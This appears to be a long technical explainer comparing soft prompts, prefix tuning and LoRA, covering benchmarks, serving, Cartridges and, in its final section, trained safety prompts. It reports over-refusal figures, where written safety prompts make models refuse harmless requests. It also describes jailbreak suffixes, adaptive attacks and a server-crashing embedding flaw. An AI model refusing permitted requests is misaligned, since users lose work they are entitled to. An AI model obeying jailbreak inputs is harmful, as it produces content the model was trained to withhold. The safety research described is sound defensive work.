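The derivation begins with the usual output of a head with a prefix, in which the virtual tokens' share of attention depends on the text. Wang and colleagues replace this varying share with a fixed mixing ratio. They then approximate each match score $e^{q\cdot k}$ by a product $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a simple function applied to every number in a vector. The query can now move outside the sum over the virtual tokens:

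$$\sum_{j}\phi(q_t)^\top\phi(p^K_j)\,p_j^{V\top}=\phi(q_t)^\top\Big(\sum_{j}\phi(p^K_j)\,p_j^{V\top}\Big)$$

The part in brackets is a matrix that doesn't depend on the text. Wang and colleagues therefore train a matrix $M$ directly in its place and no longer need any virtual tokens. They also drop the mixing ratio and the normalisation, because training can absorb them. The result is

$$\text{out}_t=\text{out}^0_t+\phi(q_t)^\top M$$

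In the main version, $\phi$ is the ELU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and bends negative ones smoothly towards −1.

In the earlier single-head example, a virtual token took half of the attention, which reduced the text's contribution from 0.6 to 0.3 and raised the output to 1.3. With the new formula, a query of 1 and an $M$ of 0.7 also give 1.3, but the text still contributes its full 0.6. The added 0.7 does not depend on the text's length.

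The matrices give this method many more parameters than a typical prefix. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so one 128 × 128 matrix per head adds up to 16.8 million parameters. Wang and colleagues report 16.9 million, about as many as a LoRA of rank 32.

It's doubtful whether PrefixMemory-Tuning is still prefix tuning. It has no learned keys and values to load into a key-value cache. If $\phi$ left its input unchanged, the added term would be a linear function of the token's vector, much like a LoRA update with one of its two matrices frozen. Good results for PrefixMemory-Tuning are therefore weak evidence that ordinary prefixes work well.

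### How the redesign scored

In the main test, Wang and colleagues trained on one example per class and averaged the accuracy over five draws of examples. The tasks were labelling the emotion in a Reddit comment (GoEmotions, 28 classes), sorting encyclopedia abstracts by type (DBpedia, 14 classes) and answering questions about dates (from BIG-bench, 6 classes). LoRA+ is a variant that gives LoRA's two matrices different learning rates.

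| Task and model | PrefixMemory-Tuning | LoRA | LoRA+ | Full fine-tuning | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 45.2 | 36.2 | 39.4 | 32.7 | 5.6 |
| Emotions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 37.3 | 26.8 | 32.7 | 37.8 | 21.2 |
| Abstracts, LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 92.7 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 61.3 |
| Abstracts, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 96.9 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 82.0 |
| Dates, LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 71.2 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 38.8 | 21.3 |
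| Dates, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.6 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 52.0 |

PrefixMemory-Tuning beat LoRA by an average of 8.1 points and ordinary prefix tuning by 29.4. Its average lead was only 3.3 points over LoRA+, which gives LoRA better learning rates.

The prefix results are similarly doubtful. On LLaMA2, the prefix scored 21.3 percent on a task where guessing gives about 17, and 5.6 percent on another where guessing gives about 4, which suggests that training failed. Wang and colleagues report only one learning rate, 0.00002, and prefix tuning is sensitive to the learning rate. A properly tuned prefix might still have lost to LoRA, but probably by less.

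Wang and colleagues also compared PrefixMemory-Tuning with LoRA in larger tests, but did not report results for ordinary prefixes. After training on 50,000 critiques of mathematical solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60.0 percent of AMC 2023 competition problems with PrefixMemory-Tuning and 47.5 percent with LoRA. On Minerva-Math the scores were 62.5 and 23.9. PrefixMemory-Tuning's gains were also somewhat larger than LoRA's in three tests of training on human preferences or example answers. They call the method a proof of concept and say they have yet to test its design choices thoroughly.

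Such comparisons warrant caution because researchers may spend more time tuning their own method than its competitors. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's software library contains more than 40 methods for training few parameters, and that almost every one has a paper claiming to beat LoRA. In Hugging Face's own test, which trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, rescaling LoRA's contribution raised accuracy from 48.1 to 53.2 percent with almost no extra memory, so a new method could beat standard LoRA by several points and still lose to this variant.

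### Independent tests on current models

*PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compares seven existing methods and does not propose a new one. The comparison trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 27 datasets covering language understanding, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Its average score combines several measures, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | What training changes | Trained numbers | Average score |
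|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Low-rank additions to weight matrices | 14,680,064 | 80.1 |
| LNTuning | Normalisation layers | 266,240 | 77.8 |
| BitFit | Constants added to queries and values | 163,840 | 75.3 |
| IA³ | Factors that rescale internal vectors | 196,608 | 74.7 |
| P-Tuning | Input vectors, through an extra network | 53,130,752 | 51.7 |
| Prompt tuning | 100 input vectors | 409,600 | 50.0 |
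| Prefix tuning | 32 positions at every layer, through an extra network | 34,177,536 | 45.9 |

P-Tuning here is the original method, which uses an LSTM as its extra network, so these results don't cover P-tuning v2. Too few parameters can't explain the soft prompts' low scores, because BitFit and IA³ trained fewer than half as many parameters as prompt tuning and scored about 25 points higher.

The untrained model's unweighted average score on the 27 datasets is about 57, higher than that of any of the three soft-prompt methods, so training a soft prompt made the model worse on average. A prompt that left the model's behavior unchanged would have scored higher, so these results don't show the best that soft prompts can do. Belanec and colleagues attribute the soft prompts' F1 scores of 0 on some datasets mostly to models that gave every input the same label, and they say that better results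 would probably need separate tuning for each dataset.

They used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method, which is unusually low for training input vectors. On CommitmentBank, with 250 training examples, ten passes in batches of four take about 560 steps. With an Adam-type optimizer, each number in the prompt can move by roughly 0.03 over the whole run. Janusko and colleagues, whose prompts improved every model they tried, used a learning rate of 0.03, which allows about the same movement in one step.

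Something besides the learning rate, either in the setup or in the method itself, must also have limited prompt tuning's performance. MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, has 392,702 training examples, so ten passes take almost 900,000 steps. Prompt tuning still scored only 59.9, compared with 59.2 for the untrained model and 91.1 for LoRA.

Input-layer prompts are probably of some use on current models, given recent successes such as those of Zhang and colleagues. The results suggest that LoRA works with default settings across many datasets, while soft prompts need a recipe that suits the model and task.

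Practitioners have also moved toward LoRA. Hugging Face looked at 20,834 model descriptions that mention exactly one parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, and 98.4 percent of them mention LoRA. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as standard and both prompt tuning and prefix tuning as niche methods. Hugging Face points out that popularity is poor evidence of quality, because LoRA's head start brought it more tutorials and better software support, which attracted more users.

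### What the model forgets

Deleting a soft prompt, or a LoRA kept separate from the model's weights, restores the original model exactly. Full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights. Even with a soft prompt, users are still affected by any abilities the model loses while the prompt is in place.

Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* lists less forgetting of prior knowledge as an advantage of training fewer parameters, but freezing the weights alone doesn't guarantee this. In the comparison described earlier, a prefix of 32 virtual tokens changed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's internal representations far more than LoRA did. PrefixMemory-Tuning fell in between, with a similarity score of 0.94.

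In *PEFT-Bench*, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made it worse at solving them. The model scored 79.2 percent without training, 73.6 after prompt tuning, 69.1 after LoRA and 37.8 after prefix tuning. Belanec and colleagues suggest that it learned the form of the answers but became worse at getting them right. Prompt tuning lowered the score least, but this doesn't mean that it preserves the model's abilities in general, because it scored below the untrained model on 20 of the other 26 datasets.

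A developer can measure forgetting directly. Hugging Face's *PEFT method comparison*, a continuously updated benchmark, tracks how training changes the model's loss on a sample of Wikipedia text. A soft prompt has to be attached during the test. The test should also include some tasks that users will need but the training data didn't cover, because a model that predicts Wikipedia text well may still have lost the ability to solve problems or follow instructions.

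### Data, memory and training time

The belief that prefixes suit small datasets comes mainly from Li and Liang's results with 50 to 500 examples. Recent experiments don't support choosing prefixes over LoRA for that reason. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 6 to 28 examples in total, prefixes were far behind. In *PEFT-Bench*, LoRA scored 83.9 on CommitmentBank, compared with 41.3 for prompt tuning and 49.8 for prefix tuning. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of safety and fairness after such training, also notes that prompt tuning may do poorly with little data. Wang and colleagues' tests and *PEFT-Bench* both have the training problems already described. But Li and Liang compared prefixes only with full fine-tuning, which has many more weights to overfit, so LoRA may share most of the advantage they found.

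Prompt tuning trains the fewest parameters, but it doesn't necessarily need the least memory. Belanec and colleagues published a penalty for memory use, $1/(1+M/94)$, where $M$ is the average peak memory in gigabytes. Solving for $M$ from the published penalties gives about 42 GB for prompt tuning and 28 GB for both LoRA and prefix tuning. They saw sharp peaks in memory use during the first 1,000 steps of prompt tuning and suspect that adding the prompt directly to the input caused them. The 100 virtual tokens also pass through every layer like ordinary text, and they probably more than doubled the length of many inputs.

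Neither prefix tuning nor LoRA is clearly faster to train. On LLaMA2-7B, Wang and colleagues measured 6.3 training steps per second for prefix tuning and 8.2 for a LoRA of rank 32. On Qwen2.5-3B, prefix tuning was faster, at 7.9 steps per second compared with 6.5 for LoRA. These differences will usually matter less than how many steps training takes and how many learning rates a developer has to try.

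### Which method to try

Hugging Face's documentation advises trying ordinary prompting before any training, to see whether the model can already do the task. If an ordinary prompt isn't enough, the choice depends mainly on the task, how much tuning the developer can do and whether the weights have to stay unchanged. The recommendations in the table are for open-weight models, since all four methods need access to the model's internals.

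| Situation | Method to try first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary task, with little time for tuning | LoRA | Fairly strong. It led an independent comparison on 27 datasets, but on one model and with the same learning rate for every method. |
| A hard prompt gives the right behaviour, but unreliably | Prompt tuning, keeping the written instructions | Moderate. Janusko and colleagues found gains in all 12 combinations of model and rating type, but only for rating chatbot replies. |
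| Many tasks or users share one unchanged model | Prompt or prefix tuning, with LoRA as a comparison | Strong for the small storage, weaker for quality, which needs a test on each task. |
| An older or small model that must stay frozen, with a soft prompt as the only option | Vectors at every layer | Strong for models of 2021 with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, uncertain for small current models. |
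| Fewer than 500 examples | LoRA, then a well-tuned prefix | Weak. Prefixes beat full fine-tuning in 2021 and lost to LoRA in 2025, perhaps because of poor training. |
| Inputs that will differ from the training data | LoRA or a soft prompt rather than full fine-tuning | Moderate but old. The gains varied widely between datasets, and the early papers didn't include LoRA. |
| A skill that the model lacks | LoRA or full fine-tuning | Strong in very small networks, indirect for large models. |
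| Much data, long outputs and enough memory for every weight | Full fine-tuning, with LoRA as a cheaper comparison | Moderate against prefixes, from summarising in 2021. Weak against LoRA. |
| Multi-step reasoning that the model already does well | A better hard prompt before any training | Moderate. All seven methods lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, but other training data might have helped. |

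## Storing, serving and reusing learned prompts

A trained soft prompt is a small file, and using it takes little more compute than running the frozen model alone. Finding a server that accepts it can be harder. LoRA now largely matches the serving advantage that Li and Liang claimed for prefixes, and some software that once supported soft prompts no longer does.

### What the developer saves and loads

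In prompt tuning, the developer saves the matrix of trained vectors, and the server puts it in front of the embeddings of each request. In prefix tuning, the developer saves the keys and values for every layer. The server copies them into the first slots of the key-value cache and starts computing at the first token of the user's text.

With a GPT-type model, a developer can also turn an input-layer prompt into a prefix by running it through the network once and saving its keys and values, which are the same for every request. The file becomes larger, but the server no longer has to process the virtual tokens. This doesn't work with T5's encoder, where the prompt's keys and values depend on the input.

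At two bytes per number, the parameter counts given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B lead to these file sizes:

| What the developer saves | Size for one task | Size for 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, 20 virtual tokens | 0.16 MB | 1.6 GB |
| Prefix tuning, 20 virtual tokens | 2.6 MB | 26 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16, query and value matrices | 13.6 MB | 136 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | 160 TB |

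Most of the storage saving comes from not storing whole models, which LoRA also avoids. Ten thousand LoRAs fit on one ordinary disk, so storage alone is rarely a reason to choose a soft prompt over LoRA.

When a prompt is in use, each virtual token takes the same amount of GPU memory with prompt tuning as with prefix tuning. Every position in the cache holds 65,536 numbers, or 131 kB, whether it is for a word or a virtual token, so twenty virtual tokens take 2.6 MB. Requests that use the same prompt can share one copy.

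The added computation is also small. For every new token, each layer multiplies the query's 4,096 numbers by the keys at each position, then does as many multiplications again to weight the values. Across 32 layers, that makes 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 multiplications per position, or 5.2 million for 20 virtual tokens. The model's weights need about 8 billion, so the prompt adds less than 0.1 percent. The LoRA in the table adds about 6.8 million if the developer keeps it separate from the weights, and none if it is merged into them. Li and Liang found that longer prefixes had a negligible effect on speed, although they only tried prefixes of up to a few hundred positions.

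### Different prompts in one batch

A GPU works most efficiently when it processes many requests together, because it then reads the model's weights once for the whole batch. Suppose one user wants a table described, another wants a summary and a third wants a chatbot reply rated. With soft prompts, the server puts a different matrix in front of each text:

$$[P_1;X_1],\quad [P_2;X_2],\quad [P_3;X_3]$$

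All three sequences then pass through the same frozen weights. With prefixes, the server loads different keys and values into each request's part of the cache. Full fine-tuning doesn't allow this, because each request would need its own model.

In 2021, Li and Liang wrote that other lightweight methods couldn't mix users in a batch either. They had adapters in mind, which differ from user to user. But this makes mixed batches harder to program, not impossible. For LoRA, the output of an adapted matrix for request $i$ is

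$$W_0x_i+B_{u(i)}A_{u(i)}x_i$$

where $u(i)$ is the user who sent the request. The server can compute the large product $W_0x_i$ for the whole batch at once and then add each user's small correction separately. Only a LoRA that the developer has merged into the weights rules this out.

Current serving software does work this way. The open-source server vLLM, for example, can apply different LoRAs to different requests in the same batch. The 2021 claim now holds only in that prefixes are simpler to serve. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025), a paper on trained caches that replace long documents, points out that servers already manage a separate cache for each user and can load a prefix into it with existing mechanisms, while LoRA needs custom infrastructure to serve many users efficiently. The difference hardly matters to a developer whose server already has that infrastructure.

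### Combining several prompts for one task

Mixed batches also make it efficient to combine prompts by voting. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task on the same frozen T5 model with 11 billion parameters. For each question, they put five copies in one batch, each with a different prompt, and took the most common answer. The vote scored 91.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with an average of 90.5 for the single prompts and 91.0 for the best prompt on each task.

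Five fine-tuned copies of this model would take 210 GiB, while five prompts of 100 virtual tokens take about 8 MB. But the server does five times as much computation per question as with one prompt. That is a lot of extra computation for a gain of 0.3 points over the best single prompt, though a developer who can't tell in advance which prompt is best gains more. Voting also requires short answers that can match exactly. The largest gains were on tasks where the single prompts still made many mistakes, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where accuracy rose from 76.2 to 77.4 percent.

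### Who can train and use a soft prompt

Training a learned prompt requires gradients, so someone with access to the model's weights has to do it. Using the prompt requires a way to insert vectors at the embedding layer or in the key-value cache. A customer who can only send text to a commercial model can do neither, and has to use a hard prompt.

A hosting service can train and serve soft prompts for its customers. The service described in IBM's *Prompt tuning* took pairs of inputs and outputs, trained the vectors and offered the result as a tuned version of the model, to which customers sent ordinary text. IBM has been withdrawing this feature. It deprecated prompt tuning in its cloud service on 19 June 2025, according to *What's new for watsonx as a Service*, and the cloud documentation announces a removal without giving a date. In December 2025, IBM removed prompt tuning from the version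 that customers install themselves. Upgrading deletes prompts already in use, according to IBM's *What's new and changed in watsonx.ai*.

IBM didn't explain the decision in the release notes. The same release added LoRA to the graphical tool for tuning models and removed several older models, including two that IBM had deprecated on the same day as prompt tuning. IBM may therefore have withdrawn prompt tuning partly to clear out old technology. Customers who relied on the service had to retrain with another method.

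Support is better for training on one's own hardware, where Hugging Face's PEFT library offers prompt tuning, prefix tuning and P-tuning. Its version of prefix tuning differs from Li and Liang's in two ways that can hurt results. It starts from random values by default, and in encoder-decoder models it adds the prefix only to the decoder, which Hugging Face warns may work less well. Transformers, the company's main library for running models, can load a LoRA directly, but Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* directs users of soft prompts to PEFT.

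PEFT is convenient for experiments, but a busy service normally needs a dedicated inference server. vLLM once supported soft prompts through a feature called prompt adapters. Each request included the name and location of a stored soft prompt and its number of virtual tokens, and the server loaded the prompt. The developers removed the feature in version 0.10.0 while removing an older engine's code.

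Input-layer prompts can still be supplied another way, as embeddings in the request. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes how a request can carry a matrix with one row per position. In a chat request, the matrix can go anywhere among the text, including inside the system message, and the server adds the chat template around it. In the simpler completion interface, the matrix always comes first and the sender has to supply any template. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* explains that vLLM stores the embeddings with each request and tracks them in every batch, so different users can have different prompts. The prompt-embedding interface does not accept the keys and values of a prefix.

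The feature is off by default because a malformed matrix can crash the server. According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj*, this default blocks the attack but doesn't fix the underlying fault, which remains for anyone who turns the feature on. vLLM's developers advise enabling it only for trusted users.

A developer can avoid much of this risk by accepting only text from users and having the developer's own program insert the vectors. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a similar arrangement for NIM, its packaged model server, in which a proxy checks each request, turns the text into embeddings and forwards them. Such a proxy could also add a saved soft prompt before the text embeddings. NIM supports embeddings only when it runs on vLLM, not on TRT-LLM or SGLang, the other two engines it offers.

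### Why a prompt may fail on another model

A hard prompt can move to a new model because that model looks up its own embeddings for the words. A soft prompt consists of the vectors themselves, and their effect depends on the model's weights.

Two models can behave identically on all text and still respond differently to the same soft prompt. For example, one can swap the first two numbers in every token embedding and make the matching swap wherever the model's weights read or write those numbers. The new model gives the same answer as the old one to every text. But a soft prompt trained on the old model still has its numbers in the old order, so the new model treats the first number in each prompt vector as the second, and the second as the first.

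Separately trained models have very different weights, so there is no reason to expect a prompt trained for one to work on another. Often it won't even load, because an input-layer prompt needs a model with the same embedding width, and a prefix needs the same number of layers and the same size of keys and values. The settings that PEFT saves with a prompt, listed in Hugging Face's *Configuration*, include the numbers of layers and attention heads. Comparing them with the model's can reveal a mismatch in shape, but not a change in weights that leaves the shape the same.

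The second case is more dangerous because the prompt loads without an error. When a company updates a model by training it further, most of the model's internal arrangement probably survives, and an old prompt may still partly work. The developer should repeat the full evaluation after each update to find out how well it works. It helps to store the exact model version and chat template with every prompt.

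If the old and new models share a vocabulary, the developer can try to translate an input-layer prompt. The embedding matrices $E_{\text{old}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$, here with one row per token, provide many matched pairs of vectors, from which ordinary least squares finds a matrix $M$:

$$\min_M\ \lVert E_{\text{old}}M-E_{\text{new}}\rVert^2,\qquad P_{\text{new}}=P_{\text{old}}M$$

In the swap example, this recovers the right prompt exactly. With real models the match is only approximate, and trained vectors may lie far from any token's embedding, where the fit is least reliable. It is therefore better to retrain from the translated prompt than to use it as is. It is usually simplest to keep the training data and train again.

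### Cartridges: a prefix in place of a long document

Eyuboglu and colleagues use prefix tuning to shrink the cache for a long text that many users ask about, such as a company's annual report. The full cache can fill a GPU's memory. For Llama-3.1-8B and a document of 100,000 tokens, it takes about 13 GB, and attending to the document takes about 26 billion multiplications for each new token of the answer, more than three times as many as the model's weights require. Their replacement, called a Cartridge, is a much smaller cache trained to make the frozen model answer as if the whole document were in its context. A Cartridge with 2,048 positions would take 0.27 GB.

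The obvious way to train a Cartridge is to have the model predict the document's own text. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this and got a cache that reproduced the document almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model did badly on other kinds of questions about it. Their solution, Self-Study, has the model produce its own training conversations:

1. The software takes a piece of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and puts it in the model's context.
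2. A general instruction asks the model to start a conversation, for example by asking a question or requesting a summary. None of the instructions refer to the particular document.
3. A second copy of the model, with the same piece in its context, answers.
4. The software removes the piece, puts the Cartridge in its place and trains the Cartridge to give the same next-token probabilities as the model that could see the text.

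The loss for the last step is

$$\min_Z\sum_{(x,c)}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(\cdot\mid c,x_{<i})\ \big\|\ F_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)$$

where $c$ is the piece of the document, $x$ the conversation, $F$ the frozen model and $Z$ the Cartridge. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. Copying the full distribution gives the Cartridge more information than predicting only the token that was drawn. On a test of translating Kalamang, a language with few speakers, from a textbook, it raised the translation score from 24.9 to 33.5 with the same conversations.

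The tests used documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. On average, Cartridges matched the quality of having the document in context with 38.6 times less memory, and a server handling many users could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving ranged from about 10 times on questions about medical records to about 100 times on questions about scientific papers. Methods that shrink an existing cache without training lost quality when they halved its size. Because the training uses pieces of the document, the whole document can be longer than the model's context. With a Cartridge for the full 484,000-token textbook, the model scored 11.0 points higher than with the first 130,000 tokens in context, and matched its score with a 60,000-token version that people had edited for the task.

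Starting values mattered a great deal, as in earlier work on prefixes. On the medical records, accuracy was 29.9 percent with random starting values, 51.3 percent with the keys and values of random tokens, and 55.3 percent with those of the document's first tokens. Starting from token keys and values, Eyuboglu and colleagues could train the prefix directly, without Li and Liang's extra network. The code change that added Cartridges to the PEFT library, shown in SemanticDiff's *FEAT Add cartridges to PEFT (#2953)*, also makes these starting values available for ordinary prefix tuning.

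At the same memory size of about 0.6 GB, the prefix beat LoRA by 4.5 points on the translation test and did less damage to unrelated abilities. As LoRA grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7 to 45.3 percent, while a prefix growing to 0.96 GB lowered it only to 54.3. But a LoRA of this size is almost 80 times the size of the one in the table above and far larger than developers normally train, so the comparison provides little evidence about LoRA in ordinary use. The results do show that a well-trained prefix can hold a large amount of new information if it is long. The Cartridges had between 128 and 8,192 positions, compared with the 20 to 100 that suffice for most tasks.

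Two Cartridges trained separately can also work together. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined the caches for pairs of annual reports, such as those of Pepsi and AMD, and asked questions that required both reports. Without further training, the model predicted the reference answers much better with the joined caches than with either cache alone, or with as much of the two reports as fitted into the context. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) proposes that the caches' keys act as routers that different Cartridges can share. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) applies the same training objective to large collections of documents.

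The main drawback of a Cartridge is the compute needed to train it. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training one to match the full document's performance took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, while reading the document into an ordinary cache takes a single forward pass. A server can also store and reuse the ordinary cache, so the main benefit of training is lower memory use. This is worthwhile for a textbook or an annual report that many people consult, but not for a document that changes every day or that one person asks about once.

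## Training one fixed prompt for safe behaviour

A developer can train one soft prompt that goes before every request and makes the model refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. In several experiments with small open-weight models, such prompts reduced harmful answers much more than written safety prompts did. It is less certain how well they resist determined attackers. Only one study below tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and these attacks succeeded about ten times as often as standard ones.

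### Why training on refusals alone fails

Suppose the training data contains only harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. A prompt that makes the model refuse everything brings the loss close to zero, and a prompt that makes it refuse only harmful requests does no better. Indiscriminate refusal is probably also easier to learn, because the attention formula showed that a virtual token mostly pushes a layer's output in a fixed direction, and the same push towards refusal on every request is enough. The result is over-refusal, in which the model also refuses harmless requests.

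The remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data. A prompt that makes the model refuse everything then has a high loss, because it makes the helpful answers improbable. The loss is low only if the model treats the two kinds of request differently.

The data can also include answers that the model should avoid, such as a harmful answer to a harmful request. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of an answer, the loss for that token is

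$$\begin{cases}-\log p_t & \text{in an answer to imitate}\\ -\log(1-p_t) & \text{in an answer to avoid}\end{cases}$$

The second line is the unlikelihood loss, which grows as an unwanted token becomes more probable. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, found this term essential when they trained safety prompts on example answers.

The harmless requests also need to be chosen carefully, because if they are all about cooking and travel, the model can learn to refuse anything that contains a suspicious word. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 write pairs of requests built on the same verb, such as "How to dispose of evidence after committing a crime?" and "How to dispose of recyclable materials properly?" They kept 100 requests of each kind, averaging 14.0 tokens for the harmful ones and 13.8 for the harmless ones, so the model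 can't tell them apart by verb or length. They also point out that ordinary training on safety data needs some general data, or the model gets worse at other tasks.

### What a written safety prompt changes inside the model

Zheng and colleagues first asked whether written safety prompts work by helping the model recognise harmful requests or only by making refusals more likely. They tested eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 Chat, CodeLlama-Instruct, Vicuna, Orca 2, and two versions each of Mistral-Instruct and OpenChat. The written prompts were the official Llama 2 and Mistral prompts and a shortened version of the Llama 2 prompt.

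For every request, they recorded the top layer's output vector at the last input position, which the model uses to predict the first token of its answer. They then plotted these vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Without any safety prompt, harmful and harmless requests formed largely separate groups. Adding safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, towards the region where the model refuses more often, but didn't noticeably separate them further.

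This movement also appears in the answers. Zheng and colleagues drew 20 answers to each request and counted the requests that the model refused at least once. With the official Llama 2 prompt, this share rose from 4 to 21 percent of harmless requests for Llama 2 Chat, and from 6 to 20 percent for CodeLlama-Instruct. The average for all eight models rose from 1.4 to 7.9 percent. The refusal rate for individual answers was lower, at 5.6 percent of Llama 2 Chat's answers to harmless requests.

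The written prompts reduced harmful answers. With the official Llama 2 prompt, the share of harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer fell from 37 to about 5 percent on average. But the effect depended on the model and the wording. With the shortened prompt, the older Mistral-Instruct still complied with 55 percent of harmful requests.

The frozen model already represents the distinction that the task needs, so a soft prompt only has to link it to refusing. This fits the rule of thumb that prompts select existing skills. However, the requests were unusually clear. Zheng and colleagues had removed doubtful ones, such as how to smuggle important documents past a security checkpoint, and the two groups may overlap much more for requests like that.

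### Directed Representation Optimization

Zheng and colleagues' method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), trains the prompt to move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless requests away from it. It has four steps:

1. The developer runs the 200 requests through the model without a safety prompt and with each of the three written ones, and records the vector $x$ at the last input position each time.
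2. Principal component analysis reduces each vector to four numbers, $g(x)=V^\top(x-a)$, where $a$ is the centre of the data and the columns of $V$ are the four main directions.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict from these four numbers how often the model refuses. Its score is $f_r(x)=w_r^\top g(x)+b_r$, and $w_r$ is the refusal direction.
4. The developer turns one written safety prompt into its token embeddings and trains these as a soft prompt.

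The loss in the last step compares two vectors for the same request: $x_0$ with the original written prompt and $x_P$ with the trained prompt. Their difference in score is

$$s=f_r(x_P)-f_r(x_0)=w_r^\top\big(g(x_P)-g(x_0)\big)$$

which measures how far training has moved the request along the refusal direction. With $\sigma$ as the function that turns a score into a probability, the loss is

$$L_r=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(s) & \text{for a harmful request}\\ -\log(1-\sigma(s)) & \text{for a harmless request}\end{cases}$$

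At the start, $s=0$ and the loss is 0.69 for every request. If training raises $s$ by 2 for a harmful request and lowers it by 2 for a harmless one, the loss falls to 0.13 for both. If training raises $s$ by 2 for both, the loss is 0.13 for the harmful request but 2.13 for the harmless one, an average of 1.13. A general push towards refusal, which written prompts produce, therefore gives a higher loss than no change.

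DRO adds two further terms. One has the same form as $L_r$ but uses a regression that predicts whether a request is harmful, to keep the two groups distinguishable. The other protects the rest of the vector. In Llama 2 Chat the vector has 4,096 dimensions and the loss so far steers only four, so training could distort the others and spoil the model's answers. If the columns of $U$ are the remaining directions and $n$ is the length of the vector, this term is

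$$L_U=\lVert U^\top(x_P-x_0)\rVert^2/n$$

and enters the total with a weight of 0.001.

The loss uses only the vector from which the model begins its answer, so the developer doesn't need to collect examples of good refusals and helpful replies. The method does need answers beforehand to measure how often the model refuses. Training took 160 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

### How well the trained prompts worked

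The main tests used requests unlike those in training. MaliciousInstruct contains 100 harmful questions covering ten kinds of intent, and Zheng and colleagues also used 100 harmful commands from AdvBench. LlamaGuard, a separate guard model that labels text as safe or unsafe, had classified the answers to harmful requests in the first experiment. AlpacaEval measures general quality as the percentage of answers that another model rates above those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives averages over the eight models, with soft prompts that started from the official Llama 2 prompt. Plain prompt tuning started from the same prompt and used the same 200 requests, but trained on example answers.

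| | No prompt | Written prompt | Plain prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with MaliciousInstruct (%) | 46.9 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Complied with AdvBench (%) | 49.4 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Complied with AdvBench plus a jailbreak suffix (%) | 54.1 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Wins on AlpacaEval (%) | 65.9 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 |

DRO also reduced the refusal rate on 100 new harmless requests from 7.1 percent with the written prompt to 2.0 percent. Harmful answers and over-refusal both fell, which could not happen if DRO had only made the model more likely to refuse every request. The new requests came from the same procedure as the training requests, so the test gives little evidence about other kinds of harmless requests.

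General quality held up less consistently than it appears to in the table. When DRO started from Mistral's official prompt, the AlpacaEval score fell from 63.0 to 61.8, and when it started from the shortened Llama 2 prompt, the score fell from 62.6 to 59.6. These are small changes on 100 instructions per model, but they don't support a claim that DRO leaves general quality intact.

Zheng and colleagues also removed each loss term in turn. Without the refusal term, compliance on AdvBench was 10.0 percent, almost the same as with the untrained prompt. Without the term that protects the other dimensions, the AlpacaEval score fell to 52.6. Removing the harmfulness term made little difference. Training on matched requests also helped. When AdvBench commands replaced the harmful questions in training, safety stayed the same but the AlpacaEval score dropped to 59.0, probably because the model could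 tell the groups apart by their format.

Plain prompt tuning even made some models less safe. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. With a jailbreak suffix added, Llama 2 Chat complied with 27 percent of AdvBench requests after plain prompt tuning, compared with none under the written prompt. For CodeLlama-Instruct, the figures were 13 and 1 percent. The training data may explain this. Llama 2 Chat had refused every harmful request when Zheng and colleagues collected example answers, so its "answers to avoid" were 166 refusals of harmless requests. The unlikelihood loss therefore trained the prompt only to make refusals less likely. A developer who uses this loss should check that the unwanted answers include both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, and take some from another model if necessary.

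The trained vectors stayed close to where they started. For 18 of the 24 prompts, the nearest vocabulary tokens were still exactly the words of the written prompt. A developer therefore can't tell from the nearest words whether a safety prompt has been trained well or tampered with.

Zheng and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. They used the same jailbreak suffixes, found by a search on Llama 2 Chat, for all eight models and all prompts. They write that safety prompts are far from sufficient without continual safety training.

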